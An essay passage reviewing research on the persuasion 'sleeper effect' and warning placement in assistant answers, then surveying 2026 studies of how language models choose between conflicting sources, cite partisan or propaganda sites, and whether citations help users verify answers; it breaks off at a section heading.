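During the Second World War, the US Army showed soldiers a series of films called *Why We Fight*. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield surveyed soldiers either five days or nine weeks after one of these films and compared them with soldiers who hadn't seen it. As Kumkale and Albarracín recount in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), the difference in opinion between viewers and non-viewers was larger after nine weeks than after five days. This was surprising because persuasion usually fades.

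In their 1949 book, the three researchers offered four explanations. The one that caught on was that people forget the source of information faster than the information itself. A soldier might distrust the army's film at first, then remember its content without remembering where he had seen it. But the researchers had compared soldiers who saw the film with soldiers who didn't, so they couldn't tell whether distrust had kept anyone from believing it.

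The forgetting account soon looked doubtful, because most of Hovland and Weiss's students could still recall the sources after four weeks. The two researchers therefore proposed *dissociation*, the idea that people can still name a claim's source when asked, but the source no longer comes to mind when they think about the claim.

If dissociation is right, a reminder of the source should bring the doubt back. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953. Among people who had heard a message from a distrusted source, agreement later fell slightly if the researchers reminded them of the source and rose slightly if they didn't. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

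Later researchers separated two patterns that the early studies had conflated. In a *relative* sleeper effect, belief in a discounted message falls less than belief in the same message from a trusted source. The trusted source loses its advantage, but nobody necessarily becomes more convinced. In an *absolute* sleeper effect, belief in the discounted message rises, and by more than it does among people who never saw the message. An assistant's user would then believe a dubious claim more firmly a month later than when she closed the chat. Researchers also have to rule out a third pattern, in which a message annoys people into disagreeing with it and they later return to their original opinion.

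*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports that researchers often found the relative effect but seldom the absolute one. Thomas Cook reviewed 13 relevant experiments in 1971 and found little evidence of an absolute effect. Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald then ran seven tests with 656 people and found only the relative effect. Other reviewers concluded that researchers would do better to accept that the absolute effect didn't exist.

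### Four conditions for a fair test

Charles Gruder, Cook and colleagues replied in 1978 that most of these experiments could not have found the effect even if it was real. They argued that a fair test has to meet four conditions:

- the message persuades people when it comes without a discounting cue;
- the cue cancels that persuasion at first;
- the message and the cue come apart in people's memory before the second measurement;
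- they come apart soon enough for the message still to have some influence.

Belief is unlikely to rise much after people forget the cue unless the cue lowered belief at first and the message was persuasive on its own.

Gruder's team gave people a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week and asked them to underline its main arguments. A note after the article said its conclusion was false. Some versions of the article contained phrases such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe", which tend to make readers resist.

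One of the experiments compared five warnings of different strengths, and the strongest were followed by the largest increases in agreement with the article. Kumkale and Albarracín later calculated the effect sizes. Readers given the weakest warning were at first 0.40 standard deviations closer to the article's position than people who hadn't read it, and their agreement then rose by only 0.05. Readers given one of the strongest warnings started level with people who hadn't read the article, and their agreement then rose by 0.39.

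The team failed to get the same result with a second message, which argued against a law on turning at red lights. The note hadn't fully cancelled that message's effect, so the failure fits the four conditions. But it also meant that the evidence for the sleeper effect came from only one message, the article about working hours.

### Warnings before and after the message

Pratkanis and colleagues looked for a reliable way to produce the effect. They ran 16 experiments in which 478 people read many short messages on a computer within about an hour. Some messages praised fictitious products and came from either *Consumer Reports* or the manufacturer. Others were letters on public policy, presented as part of a television talk show, with a note that supported or attacked the writer's credibility. Participants gave their opinion either right after a message or several screens later, so the delay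 lasted minutes rather than weeks.

In the first four experiments, readers saw the source before the message, as in most earlier research. They rated products lower when the praise came from the manufacturer, but their opinions of those products never rose afterwards.

The researchers then noticed that Gruder's team had put the cue after the message, so they tried both orders in their seventh experiment. When readers learned two screens after the message that it came from the manufacturer, their opinion of the product rose over time, but it fell when they learned this before reading the message. However, opinions did not rise significantly in an almost exact repeat of that experiment, so the order couldn't be the whole explanation.

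Next the researchers tried to strengthen both the message and the cue. Asking people to write down the best argument in each message made the messages more persuasive, but readers then paid little attention to who had written them. So the researchers also had people rate the source's trustworthiness as soon as they learned who it was. This restored the initial doubt, and a weak sleeper effect appeared.

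The 16 experiments included 26 tests of the effect, half with the cue after the message and half with the cue before or with it. On a scale where 0.2 counts as small, agreement rose by an average of 0.065 when the cue came after the message. When the cue came before or with the message, agreement changed by an average of −0.016, which is indistinguishable from zero. Only five of the 26 tests were significant on their own, and four of those had the cue after the message.

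A seventeenth experiment used Gruder's article and one of his strongest notes. The researchers reached 294 of the 400 students by telephone six weeks later. Agreement with the article rose by 0.30 on the same scale when the note had followed the article, but fell slightly when the note had come first. Only 8.4% of the students could recall what the note said.

At first, the note had less effect when it came before the article. Students who read the note first were still moderately persuaded by the article, while those who read it last held opinions close to those of people who had never seen the article. A developer who tested warnings only by asking users what they believed right after an answer could therefore conclude that warnings belong at the end.

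### When the warning fades faster than the claim

Dissociation doesn't predict an order effect, because the link between a claim and its source should weaken with time whichever came first. Pratkanis and colleagues therefore proposed *differential decay*, in which the message and the cue influence opinion separately, like two opposing messages. Both influences fade, but the cue's fades faster when it comes second.

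They drew on a 1959 experiment by Norman Miller and Donald Campbell, who gave people two opposing messages in a row. Immediately afterwards, the second message had more influence, but later the first did. A warning that comes last may have the same short-lived advantage. When the warning comes first, readers may argue with the message as they read, so it never gains much influence. They may also be more likely to remember the message together with the reason for doubting it.

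Some invented numbers show how a rise can come from two influences that only ever fall. Suppose a message pushes belief up by 10 points and its influence halves every four weeks. A warning pushes belief down by 8 points, but its influence halves every week. After *t* weeks, the net effect on belief is:

10 × 2^(−t/4) − 8 × 2^(−t)

The table also shows what happens if the warning fades as slowly as the message, and if it fades quickly but starts with an influence of only 2 points.

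| Weeks | Message | Warning | Net belief | Net belief, slow-fading warning | Net belief, weak warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | −8.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 8.4 | −4.0 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 7.1 | −2.0 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 5.0 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With the original warning, belief in the message more than doubles in two weeks, then declines as memory of the message fades too. With the slow-fading warning, belief never rises. It doesn't rise with the weak warning either, because readers believed the message from the start. After eight weeks, belief is the same with the strong warning as with the weak one.

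The timing of the second measurement can also hide the effect. A researcher who measured belief at the start and again after eight weeks would see it rise from 2.0 to 2.5 and might report almost no change.

The three accounts are hard to tell apart in practice. Someone who fails to name a source may have forgotten it completely or may just need a hint, and even when someone names it correctly, it may no longer make them doubt the claim. The difference matters to an assistant's designer because only differential decay gives a reason to care where the warning goes.

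### The 2004 meta-analysis

Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports, most of them on American university students. On average, the second measurement came about 18 days after the message.

Taken together, the studies showed no absolute sleeper effect. Agreement rose by 0.08 standard deviations among people who had received a discounting cue, but it rose by the same amount among people who had seen no message. Agreement fell by 0.21 among people who had received the message from a trusted source, so there was a clear relative effect.

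The studies behind the average differed widely in their results. The next table shows how much agreement changed, in standard deviations, depending on when the cue came and how able people were to think about the message.

| | Cue before the message | Cue after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Message shown once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Message repeated | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Little or moderate prior knowledge | −0.06 | 0.05 |
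| High prior knowledge | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The pattern was the same for messages that mattered to readers personally, with a rise of 0.26 when the cue came last and a small fall when it came first. When the cue came last and people had the ability or motivation to think about the arguments, the rise was about 0.25, significantly more than among people who had seen no message. If opinions follow a bell curve, a rise of that size would move an average reader from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

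The messages were persuasive on their own, and belief later rose most where the cue had at first cancelled that persuasion. The two researchers acknowledge that this may be partly statistical, because a group that happens to score unusually low on the first test will tend to score closer to average on the second, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

In the 11 data sets that recorded whether people remembered the cue, the sleeper effect was smaller in those where more people remembered it. The length of the delay made no clear difference.

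Notes declaring a message false produced a rise of 0.22, compared with 0.02 for untrustworthy sources. Explicit warnings therefore did worse, but order explains part of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. All the notes came after the message, while most of the sources came before it. When an untrustworthy source came last, the rise was 0.09.

The experiments compared here differed in many ways at once. Most of the data sets that combined a repeated message with a late cue used Gruder's article on the four-day week, so the 0.24 in the table may be partly due to that article. Pratkanis and colleagues had already suggested that the article might be unusually well suited to producing the effect.

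The sleeper effect was strongest among people who had the knowledge or motivation to follow the arguments, so they are the most at risk. A parent who reads an assistant's answer closely because she is worried about her child has that motivation. People who rely most on a source's name are less at risk, and they tend to know little about the subject and have no opinion on it.

### Weak arguments from impressive sources

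Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017) showed in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* that people who concentrate on an impressive source may later forget that its arguments were poor. For decades researchers had assumed the opposite, that people forget the source and remember the arguments.

In their first experiment, 215 students read campaign material from a made-up student party. Some saw strong arguments from unimpressive candidates, while others saw weak arguments from impressive candidates, who were experienced students of law and politics. One weak argument was a promise to install cameras in the registrar's office so that students could check the length of the queue from home. Both combinations left students roughly neutral at first.

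The researchers then asked questions that drew students' attention to either the candidates or the arguments, and measured opinions again about 45 minutes later. The table shows the change on a scale from −5 to 5.

| | Attention on the arguments | Attention on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, unimpressive source | +0.55 | −0.53 |
| Weak arguments, impressive source | −0.26 | +0.40 |

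Opinions rose when students had focused on whichever part of the material was good. A second experiment found the same two rises and linked them to what students remembered.

The third experiment used a real dispute and a longer delay. Students in Turkey read weak arguments for joining the European Union, such as better labels on fish, under the name of a professor with a distinguished record. Those who had first rated the professor's expertise and trustworthiness became 0.44 points more favourable over the following week. Those who hadn't rated him didn't change their views.

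These effects are modest, and two of the experiments lasted only about an hour, but professionals may be vulnerable too. McCallen, Agoglia and Bennett (2020), in *Re-thinking Source Credibility*, found a similar effect when auditors received unconvincing evidence from a credible manager. The auditors tended to judge the manager's overall credibility instead of the manager's competence on the matter at hand. A documentation step that made them consider that specific competence reduced the effect.

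An assistant could cause the same problem by opening an answer about magnesium and sleep with the name of a famous hospital, then describing one small trial. A user might notice while reading that the trial is weak evidence, but remember a few weeks later only that the hospital favoured magnesium. The assistant would do better to say at the start what the hospital's view is based on.

### Does it help to put the source first?

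Other research mostly supports putting the source before the claim. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) describes an earlier review of 12 studies in which people warned before a message were less persuaded by it than people who got no warning.

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, studied how retracted information continues to influence people. They gave 435 people a fictitious news report that stated a cause for a waterworks shutdown and later retracted it. The claim and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger, and readers learned the source either just before the statement or after it. When they learned it beforehand, a blogger's claim had less lasting influence than a journalist's, and a journalist's retraction worked better than a blogger's. When they learned it afterwards, the source's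 credibility made no difference.

That is a worse result for late warnings than in the sleeper studies, where a late cue at least worked for a while. The difference may be that Pratkanis's most successful experiments had readers rate the source as soon as they learned about it. Few users of an assistant will stop to rate a source described in a line at the bottom of an answer.

But showing a warning first doesn't make its effect permanent. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, showed Americans 15 headlines, three of them false. Depending on the group, a warning covered each false headline until the reader clicked, appeared beneath it, or came after the reader had judged it. Two weeks later, 418 people rated the headlines again without any warnings. Belief in the false ones had returned in all three groups, especially when they suited the reader's politics.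 The group that had seen the warnings first did only slightly better.

Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, describes five studies that Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues ran in China using health headlines that began with words such as "Shocking!" Readers believed these headlines less than plain ones at first, but their belief rose over the following weeks, even though the word that prompted doubt had come first. In one study, it rose even among people the researchers reminded of the original wording.

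"Shocking!" is a different kind of cue from a clear statement that a claim is false, and a one-line headline contains few arguments for readers to dispute as they read. In both sets of headline studies, people also saw the same claims twice, and repetition alone can make a claim seem truer. Even so, the results suggest that an early warning helps only modestly.

### Applying this to an assistant's answers

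No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who read a doubtful claim and a warning in an assistant's answer later come to believe the claim. The nearest work concerns labels on AI-written text. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labeling policy messages as AI-generated made them no less persuasive, although most people believed the label. If a label doesn't lower belief at first, forgetting it can't produce a sleeper effect. What follows is therefore inferred from research on articles, advertisements and headlines.

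Suppose a parent asks about a clinic's stem cell treatment for autism. The assistant spends three paragraphs on how the clinic thinks the treatment works, then adds, "Note that this clinic sells the treatment and has not published a controlled trial." This closely resembles the conditions that produce the sleeper effect, because the parent cares about the subject, reads the arguments carefully, and sees the reason for doubt last.

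The assistant could begin instead with "A clinic that sells this treatment, and has not published a controlled trial of it, claims that it helps autistic children." The parent then reads the rest knowing who made the claim. A full clause about the source is probably better than a short tag such as "according to one clinic". Albarracín and colleagues reexamined the 2004 data and found that belief rose slightly when the description of the source was brief, but not when it was long.

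The assistant can also shorten its account of the clinic's case. The sleeper effect depends on a persuasive message, so a user who never reads the clinic's best arguments has less to remember after forgetting the warning. This conflicts with the rule that an assistant should present the strongest arguments for each significant view. That rule suits disputes among experts, but if the assistant applies it to a claim with almost no expert support, users could remember the arguments but not the reason to doubt them.

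Sometimes the assistant should leave the claim out. If a parent asks what support is available for an autistic child, the assistant doesn't need to mention the clinic just to warn her against it. But if she asks whether vaccines cause autism, she has already heard the claim, and the assistant should address it.

In that case, a bare "this is false" is a poor choice wherever it appears. Hey and colleagues note that retractions tend to work better when they replace the withdrawn explanation with another one, though the withdrawn one often keeps some influence even then. The assistant could tell the parent that the first signs of autism often become noticeable around the age when children get the MMR vaccine, so some children will show signs soon after the injection whether or not the vaccine causes autism.

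Forgetting is a particular problem for the view that assistants should report who says what and let users choose. "The CDC says one thing and the paediatricians say another" helps the parent weigh the two claims while she remembers who made each one. If she decides about a vaccine two months later, she may remember the claims but not their sources. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could repeat the sources when she returns to the subject, though the Chinese headline study suggests that a reminder won't always restore the doubt.

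## How language models choose between conflicting sources

An assistant has to tell better sources from worse ones whether it defers to experts, reports a dispute or gives its own verdict. In 2026 several research groups measured how models do this, some with invented facts and others in the products people use.

### Invented facts from invented sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (January 2026) tests 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. To isolate the effect of a source's name, the researchers removed anything a model might already know. They described 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other things, then changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of contradictory but equally plausible descriptions. The sources, also invented, were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users.

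The model sees the two descriptions as tables and answers a multiple-choice question about the detail that differs. The researchers don't have it write anything. They read off the probability it gives to each answer, first without sources and then with them:

source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources)

Suppose one table gives an invented museum's budget as 40 million and another gives it as 46 million. With no sources, the model assigns a 55% probability to 40 million. When the researchers attribute the first table to a government agency and the second to a social media user, that probability rises to 75%. The source preference is the difference, 20 percentage points in the agency's favour. Subtracting the original 55% removes any preference for the number itself. Models also tend to favour an option because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair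 in both orders.

All 13 models gave more weight to a table with any kind of source than to one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

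A model can rank sources consistently even when the margins between them are small. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, naming a government agency as the source gave a table a 29.6-point advantage over a table with no source, but only a 3.4-point advantage over one attributed to a social media user.

The researchers also offered a third answer, "Can't be answered", which is the sensible choice when two unfamiliar tables disagree and there is no other information. Without sources, eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, and only one, a mid-sized Qwen model from Alibaba, gave it more than 50%. Adding sources changed this very little for most models. An assistant that writes a full answer may hedge more than a model choosing between numbered options, but the result fits McNeil's complaint that AI almost never says "we don't know".

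Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to learn which ones it will follow. When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually favoured the same source as when they chose between conflicting facts, and more strongly. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, they stated a clear preference for the source they had disfavoured when choosing a fact.

### When a weak source repeats itself

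Language models stop favoring a government source when the opposing claim appears twice. The researchers gave models one agency's table and a conflicting claim from social media users, and presented that claim in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One table with two users' names on it | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
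| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 |

In the first case, the models continued to favor the government source. In the other two, all 13 models switched to the social media source. Adding a second person who agreed increased support by about 6 points, while repeating the text without adding a new person increased it by 30.

By Goldman's argument about independence, a copy should add nothing and a second independent source can add a lot, which is close to the opposite of how the models behave. Their small response to a second name is defensible, since two anonymous users may well have copied each other, but their response to a second copy is not. Responding to copies could matter a great deal in a search, where several of the results may reproduce one press release.

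Instructions help only a little. The researchers told models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

Training worked better. The researchers made pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table. A frozen copy of the model answered the version without the repeat. They then trained a second copy to match the frozen copy's probabilities on both versions, with 80% of the weight on the repeated version and 20% on the other. The second copy learned to answer as though it had seen each table once. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government agency's claim conflicted with an unattributed one. The training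 examples used only newspapers and individuals as sources, so the improvement extended to kinds of source that were not in the training data.

Training weakened the model's preference for the agency over no source, from 29.6 points to 21.5 (72.5% of the original). Its preference for the government over social media users rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. The trained model treated two users with separate tables more like two users sharing one. That is right if the second user copied the first, but a model that has learned to give matching text less weight may also give less weight to two laboratories that independently got the same result. The researchers tested the method only on Gemma 3 4B, and only with tables that matched exactly. Real pages paraphrase one another, so a model would have to recognise the copying before it could give the copies less weight.

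### The same article under different names

Real outlets have reputations that invented ones lack. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with the same content but different sources. They asked, for instance, which of two equivalent stories had higher journalistic standards. The content gave no reason to favour either source, but several models had strong and predictable preferences. Larger models had stronger preferences, and the models with strong preferences largely agreed with each other.

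Some of this is good judgement. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about medicine and 19% when they were about computer vision. A model with one level of trust for each source couldn't produce this difference, and an assistant needs the same ability to trust the CDC on one subject and doubt it on another. But this adjustment is based on the field a source is known for, and the test doesn't show that a model would trust a good medical journal less if its medical research got worse.

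The models' preferences about credentials made less sense. They consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers. But some preferred news sources with more followers and others preferred those with fewer. GPT-4.1-Mini favoured sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but sources with more when choosing between stories. The effect of an outlet's age also depended on whether the prompt gave the number of years or the founding date.

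The models also sometimes treated the same source differently under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given its full name, but only 53% of the time when given its X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues point out that an invented identity resembling a trusted one could also mislead models.

In a more realistic test, researchers used AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. Models picked one of three articles on each of 3,855 events. Most chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the outlets' names. When the researchers swapped the names between articles, the choices followed the names, so models picked an article with a right-leaning perspective more often when it carried a centrist or left-leaning outlet's name. Some of what earlier studies had interpreted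 as a preference for left-leaning content was therefore a preference for certain outlets.

Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and in some cases the preference grew. But the same researchers could easily steer models by telling them what to look for. In a test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. Similarly, a developer might get better results by telling an assistant to compare sample sizes than by telling it to ignore famous names, although none of these studies tested this.

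It isn't clear where the preferences come from. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appear with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text, but the counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News, which ranked low, appeared more often than CNN and the BBC, which ranked high.

### Newer models in real searches

Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025. *Whose Facts Win?* covers the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and the newest models in Khan and colleagues' set were two small versions of GPT-4.1. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) covers more recent models. Its set of 12 included GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and the models ran their own web searches for products, hotels and research papers.

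All 12 models favoured some websites and avoided others. To test the effect of the source's name, the researchers took pairs of search results that met the same requirements and swapped their sources without changing the text. In searches for papers, models chose the same item 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it was attributed to a preferred source than to a disfavoured one. For shopping, the range was 19 to 65 points. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

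A preferred site's name could also lead a model to choose a worse result. The researchers looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the model selected only one of them. The typical model chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from a disfavoured site. The figure was 2% when the sites were swapped and 19% when neither site was a favourite.

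Song and colleagues also showed how training can produce such a preference. They trained three small models on pairs of products from made-up shops such as Kelto and Varnis, rewarding the model for picking the product that better met the request, regardless of the shop. When Kelto's product was better in 80% of the training pairs, models later chose Kelto 70–75% of the time between two equally good products. When the training split was even, they chose it about half the time. The same method, with an even split, also removed most of the models' existing preference for Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress.

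Models relied on the name most when other information was missing. If a shopper specified a price and the listings didn't give one, some models inferred that a preferred shop would have low prices. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models the researchers tested. This suggests that giving a model a study's size and design along with the hospital's name would be a simple way to make it infer less from the name when answering medical questions. Telling the models that the shop had no relation to the price made almost no difference, much like the failed instruction in the AllSides test. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap did reduce the preference, but it replaced one assumption about the shops' prices with another.

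The models chose between shops, booking sites and places to find papers rather than settling disputes about facts, and the tests didn't include the strongest models now available. The results are relevant here because they show that a source's name still changes what 2026 models select when the text stays the same.

### Partisan sites in election answers

AI products add a search engine, company instructions and further training to a language model, so they could behave better or worse than the model alone. NewsGuard tested seven of these products on questions about the US midterm elections and published the results in *Politico* on 25 September 2026. Novaknown reports that the questions involved twelve partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six on each side. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites. Only one answer included a note that a site it cited was partisan.

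The rates ran from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, with Copilot and Perplexity at 54.2%, Claude at 50%, Gemini at 41.7% and Meta AI at 37.5%. These percentages correspond to 24 answers per chatbot, so Claude and Copilot differ by one answer. Because NewsGuard built the test around sites it already had in mind, the 48.2% average is not an estimate for election questions in general. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the text named.

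Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard attributes this to the progressive networks publishing far more during the period. If so, publishing more was enough to get a site cited, though the search engine may be more responsible for that than the model. The audit didn't measure accuracy, and a partisan site can report a candidate's position correctly.

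Chatbots can cite a site often even if it lacks a reputation or a large staff. One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, used AI to build an election guide called the Ballot Brief. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, describes tests by *The Washington Post* in which ChatGPT cited the guide in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but by the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief.

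That seems to contradict the laboratory results, in which models preferred established institutions. The likely reason is that a model can only choose among the sources its search returns. For many local races, there may be no well-known newspaper covering a candidate's record in detail, and a site written to answer voters' questions will match the search closely. The page may also benefit from being a document. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reports that models tend to treat a claim from a document as more authoritative than the same kind of claim from a user.

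Better filtering is possible. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes another group of fake local news sites, of unknown origin, aimed at important House races. ChatGPT drew on them in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study's headline figure, that 90% failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", combines three faults and does not show how common each one is.

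### Foreign propaganda

Chatbots did much better on false stories from foreign governments. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran using 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each claim, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. In July they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, and compared the answers with search results and the AI summaries that search engines show above those results.

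When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. Across all questions, the chatbots debunked the false claim about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion.

NPR also compared how often each tool failed to challenge a falsehood at all. Chatbots failed least often, followed by ordinary search results and then AI summaries. The standard for search results was lenient, because a page passed if it had even one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically, and the user would still have had to find that link. Among the summaries, Google's debunked most of the claims, Microsoft Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so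 its result is based on few answers. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

The AI tools cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them, so avoiding bad sources doesn't explain why the tools did better. Sometimes their answers included a warning about the source. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT gave an answer with a note that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. All but one of the election answers lacked this kind of check, and it was sometimes missing here too. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

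Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never reported it. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, which is a poor place for a warning if the research on the sleeper effect applies.

The difference between propaganda and local elections may be partly due to how many reliable sources cover each. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A false story about a world heritage site attracts international reporters, while a fake video about a Senate candidate may go uncontradicted for a while. One such video, which appeared on 20 October, accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee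 in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's falsehoods.

Language models can repeat misinformation even after a correction has been published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims, and got misinformation both before and after it published its corrections.

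A chatbot's country of origin also matters. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, and less because they endorsed the false claims.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025. NPR used different claims, a different set of tools and its own scoring, so the two results can't show whether AI tools have improved.

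### Reputation, repetition or track record

Goldman thought a source's track record might be the best evidence a novice could have. Models would be using that evidence if they moved further towards sources that are more often right. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, which covered 13 models up to GPT-5 and nearly 670,000 trials.

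Researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. Then they told it that a particular news site gave a different figure and asked again. The 132 sites were real, with reliability scores that combine several existing ratings. These scores are much closer to a track record than fame is, though they don't count right and wrong claims.

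The models barely distinguished between the sites. Given the same question and claim, a more reliable site moved them further than a less reliable one in only 51–52% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. How far a model moved had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. GPT-5 was the best at keeping a correct answer when a source contradicted it, at 92% of the time, but it was no better than older models at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

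Names mattered little here but a lot to Khan's and Song's models. In most of those tests the options were equally good or nearly so, and the name could determine the choice. Here the model had its own answer, and most of the figures it was given were at least double the truth or at most half of it. A model that recognises an absurd figure is right to ignore it whoever the source is, but most of the models weren't good at that either. They moved their answers towards false figures about as readily as towards true ones.

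The models can judge reliability to some extent. When the researchers had them rate each site before answering, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the established scores. Rating the site first also made the models use those judgments, since how far their answers then shifted correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. The shift correlated at only 0.09 with the established scores, so the ratings would have to improve before this step made models good judges of sources. Still, adding it takes a developer very little work.

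On this evidence, models follow reputation when the content gives them no reason to choose, and sometimes even when it favours the other source. Repetition can override reputation. There is little sign that models favour sources because they have been right more often. Song's experiment with made-up shops suggests that they can learn something like a track record, because the favoured shop had supplied the better product more often. But the models still favoured it when the products in front of them were equally good. In ordinary training, if raters reward famous names, a model will learn which sources have a good reputation, not which are usually right.

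A model can be right about vaccines and autism for poor reasons. A preference for government sources would favour the CDC's new page, but a search is likely to return many pages that repeat the older finding of no link, and that repetition may well be enough to determine the answer. Repetition could mislead the model about magnesium and sleep, where the most repeated claims may come from companies that sell magnesium. A developer could test for this by giving the model ten copies of one seller's page alongside a single good trial, and checking which source its answer follows.

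## Whether citations help people check an answer or only reassure them

If an assistant has relied on ten copies of a seller's page instead of one good trial, a user who opens the cited links will find the seller's claims on every page and may notice the mistake. But links can also make an answer look well researched to people who never open them.

Citations can raise trust in an answer by helping people check it or by only reassuring them, so the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose users believe 70% of an assistant's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If citations raise those figures to 80% and 70%, they have only reassured users, who are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If citations raise belief in right answers to 80% and lower belief in wrong ones to 45%, they have helped users check. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, average belief rises from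 65% to 75% in the first case and falls to 62.5% in the second, so an experiment that measured only average trust would make the less useful citations look better.

### Four things a citation can do

A citation can *locate* a claim by taking the reader to where somebody made it. A researcher can test this by opening the link and searching the page for the claim. A link to a 200-page report may pass this test but still be of little use, so the researcher could also time how long people take to find the passage.

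A citation *supports* a claim if the cited page gives good reason to believe the claim as firmly as the answer states it. A tester can show a person or another model only the claim and the page, and ask whether the page justifies the claim. A thorough tester also checks that page and the answer's other cited pages for anything that weakens the claim.

A citation shows a source's *standing* if the reader can tell who is behind the claim and how far to trust them on the subject. A link to The Alaska Navigator may locate a claim and support it without showing that a Republican-aligned group owns the site. To test this, researchers can ask readers who made the claim and what interest that person or group has in it, then compare the answers with the public record.

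A citation is decoration if it raises readers' trust in an answer without helping them check it. Researchers can test for this by replacing good links with irrelevant ones. If readers trust the answer just as much, and more than they would with no links, the links were decoration for those readers.

### Relevant links and random ones

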